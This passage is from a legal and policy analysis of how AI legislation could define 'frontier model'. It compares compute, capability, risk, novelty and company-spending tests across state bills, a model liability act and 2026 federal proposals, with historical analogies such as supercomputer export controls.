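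*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that technical inputs are a proxy for capabilities, which are a proxy for risk. A training method is an especially unreliable proxy because a developer might produce the same capabilities with a different method. Compute is more reliable because it tends to rise with capabilities under many different methods.

### Capabilities

The draft of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one "could reasonably expect" it to perform as well as a model trained in 2024 with that many operations. The drafters added this second test, which widened the covered class, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same performance with less compute. They later replaced it with a minimum training cost, which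 narrowed the class.

Like the bill's final version, the first test did not require generality. The simulated agent used only about a tenth of the required compute, so it would have had to meet the second test. But that test relied on benchmarks commonly used for "state-of-the-art foundation models", and most of those benchmarks are written questions. An agent that could not read them would do badly, even if it ran a warehouse better than any language model. A capability test can therefore exclude systems without language through its choice of benchmarks, even if the definition never mentions language.

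The test would have been hard to apply to language models too. No model trained with more than 10^26 operations was available in 2024, so a developer would have had to compare its model with one that nobody could yet test.

Maldonado would have Congress leave such choices to experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. The center would have to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, and update it regularly. Maldonado argues that a fixed threshold will soon cover far more models than legislators intended, citing Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Developers can also use distillation and similar techniques to make highly capable models that stay below the threshold.

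The center could include tests of laboratory work or operating unfamiliar machines, so the simulated agent could qualify. A protein model might not qualify, because Maldonado describes frontier models as general-purpose. Developers usually can't measure capabilities until after training, so the definition would work better for rules about releasing a model than for rules about training it.

### Risk

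The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from July 2026 that any state could adopt, sets no minimum compute for a frontier model. Instead, the model must meet two conditions:

- it can perform tasks in at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language, reasoning, analysis and planning;
- without meaningful human control, it could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption of critical infrastructure.

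The bill would almost certainly cover the simulated agent, which can reason and plan and could kill someone with a forklift. Language is only one of the bill's examples of a cognitive domain. The definition also doesn't require training, so it could cover a brain emulation, and a court could apply it without counting a neuromorphic chip's operations.

The bill excludes a model designed and deployed only for "a single, well-defined task within a constrained operational environment", such as a chess program. It would not exclude the simulated agent, even if the company sold it only to warehouses, because the company designed it for many tasks. The bill also excludes conventional software that follows predetermined rules and doesn't learn, adapt or go beyond its programming. Like the EU's recital 12, this leaves some doubt about whether large expert systems are covered.

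The bill's main weakness is its breadth. It could cover a small chatbot, which uses language and reasoning and might cause severe psychological harm. It could also cover the model that drives a robotaxi, which analyzes and plans, can kill people, and works on public roads, hardly a constrained environment. Yet it might miss a protein model, because the model's work doesn't clearly belong to two domains of *human* cognition and the proteins it designs can't hurt anyone until a person makes them.

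This matters less in a law about liability than in one about safety frameworks. A court would usually apply the definition after an injury, when it had some evidence of what the model could do. Developers would still have to judge in advance whether the bill covered them, because it requires them to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years.

A risk-based definition can also discourage research into risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that if dangerous properties bring a model under the law, developers have a reason not to look for them.

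### Novelty to regulators

A definition could single out models that regulators do not yet understand. No frontier AI law does this, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a precedent in the Toxic Substances Control Act, which bars companies from making a "new chemical substance" without a license. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and anything not on the list counts as new.

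A similar rule for AI would cover the simulated agent because it was unfamiliar, but might not cover another chatbot of a well-known design. Legislators wouldn't have to predict the next important kind of system, and a model would leave the class once regulators understood it.

However, deciding whether a neural network is new is much harder than looking up a chemical on a list. Every newly trained network differs from earlier ones, and a student's experimental robot might be more novel than the next frontier language model. The rule would also need a size threshold or a regulator with a procedure for sorting models.

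### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that frontier laws should apply to large developers instead of particular models. Their sample text covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a calendar year on developing broadly capable AI. The work must involve training on "extensive, diverse datasets of natural language or other modalities", so language is not essential. The text mentions deep neural networks only as a leading example.

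Once the law applied to a company, the company's duties could cover everything it built. If Google trained the simulated agent, the law would already apply to Google because of its spending on Gemini. A regulator would not have to decide whether the agent was a foundation model, or whether the twelve narrow networks described earlier were one model or twelve. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar problem about teams of small language models, which could be as dangerous as one large model even though each used much less compute.

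For a startup that built only agents, a court might still have to decide whether an agent's experience is a "dataset" and whether managing a warehouse is an "intellectual task". The startup would also have to exceed the spending threshold. Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion, would do so only if it spent nearly all of that money in one calendar year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer this approach partly because they expect compute to become a worse guide to ability, especially if methods that need less compute, such as neurosymbolic reasoning, drive progress. They also expect compute to become harder to count. For example, a developer might use a large model to find a better design for AI systems, then use that design to train a small but powerful model. It is unclear whether any of the large model's compute should count toward the small model's total.

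Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below it. They reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. The second is that smaller companies may also build very dangerous models. They admit that they have no very good answer to this, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

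Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, prefer compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures. They argue that the special challenges come from the models themselves, and that the models' creators vary considerably. They acknowledge that some specialized models are exceptions to the general link between compute and ability.

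Legislators could also combine the approaches. A law might apply to all the relevant activities of any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a law would close a gap in the state laws, which let a company with a covered language model leave an uncovered agent out of its safety framework. It would not cover a startup whose only agent was below the threshold.

### The federal bills of 2026

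The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), repeats the states' three conditions for a foundation model word for word and does not adopt any of these broader definitions. It adds that someone must make the model available or use it in interstate or foreign commerce. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

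The bill uses a company's spending only to decide which developers have the heavier duties. A large frontier developer must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion but sold nothing would not be a large frontier developer, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's test could cover it.

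An official in the Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but could not lower them or change the three conditions. Under the bill, the official must aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. But if agents became dangerous at 10^25 operations, the official could not extend the law to them.

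In October 2026, Politico published a competing draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft put ideas from the company's Advanced AI Framework into legislative language. According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), the framework is meant for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion.

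The draft bill's definition may differ from the framework's. If it used the same test without requiring a foundation model, it could cover the simulated agent's developer if that developer spent enough on research, even with no revenue. That rule would be broader for agents than the FRONTIER Act's.

The draft is more rigid in other respects. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), it would override state frontier laws and never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. If a new kind of system made the rules inadequate, only Congress could strengthen them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

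### The case for narrow wording

Narrow wording gives developers more certainty. If a definition is vague, some companies will spend money on duties they don't have, and others will break the law by accident. A compute threshold avoids much of this, because most models are so far above or below it that small differences in how developers count compute don't matter. Arnold and Bernardo compare such thresholds to speed limits. Choosing 65 miles per hour instead of 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but drivers know what the rule requires.

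It also spares developers of harmless systems from unnecessary requirements. A company with a very large weather model, for example, would gain little from writing a plan to stop the model from helping terrorists. Maldonado calls the burden of covering too many models a "compliance tax" and adds that a class with too many models is less useful for singling out exceptional dangers.

Finally, nobody has yet built a general agent like the simulated one, so legislators can't know which of its features will matter. A broad definition can go wrong, as Nevada's early definition of driverless cars did. In 2011, the state defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a person's active intervention. Critics soon noticed that the definition included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature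 had to repeal the law and write a more detailed definition.

### When a proxy stops serving its purpose

The alternative is functional wording, which defines a model by what it can do, however its developer built or trained it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, another article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives a reason to prefer this wording. Laws on new technology often regulate an easily recognized proxy instead of what legislators care about, and the proxy can stop matching their concern as the technology changes.

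The American export controls on supercomputers mentioned earlier, one of the article's main examples, were meant to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. In 1991, the government defined a supercomputer as one that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government raised the limit to 1.5 billion in 1994, 7 billion in 1996 and 12.3 billion in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, to 85 billion, over 400 times the original figure.

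By the late 1990s, buyers could link many ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Raising the limit could not solve this problem. The government kept the measure until 2006, although it had borne little relation to the purpose of the controls for nearly seven years.

Compute thresholds for AI could go out of date in the same way, and several laws provide for reviewing or changing them. But a new threshold would not solve the problem when a system's design puts it outside the rules. The clusters avoided the controls this way, and the twelve narrow networks might avoid a definition that applies to single models.

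Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common, and the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required their makers to pay royalties to the music industry. The act applied to devices that copied "digital musical recordings", a term that excluded recordings on computer hard drives. When the industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from computers, a court held that the act did not cover the player because of this exclusion. The court recognized that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but found the wording plain.

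The Rio fell outside the act because of where the music was stored, which was irrelevant to the act's purpose of controlling copies. The state AI laws would have a similar weakness if a court decided that an agent had no "data set" because it kept no records. Supporters of narrow wording could instead cite the Rio case as a warning against legislating too early, since few people owned a digital tape recorder in 1992.

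The arguments for narrow wording support a clear compute threshold much more than they support the states' three conditions on data and design, which are too vague to give developers much certainty. The threshold already excludes most small developers, so removing the conditions would mainly add specialized models above 10^26 operations and general agents whose status is now unclear.

Some of those specialized models would be harmless. Arnold and Bernardo suggest procedures for exempting a model, for instance if months of use show that it has not materially contributed to a particular risk. They also suggest that future changes to the definition cover only models that are the most advanced "in at least one domain" or that substantially increase a specified risk. Under such a rule, a regulator could cover a leading protein model without deciding that it was general-purpose.
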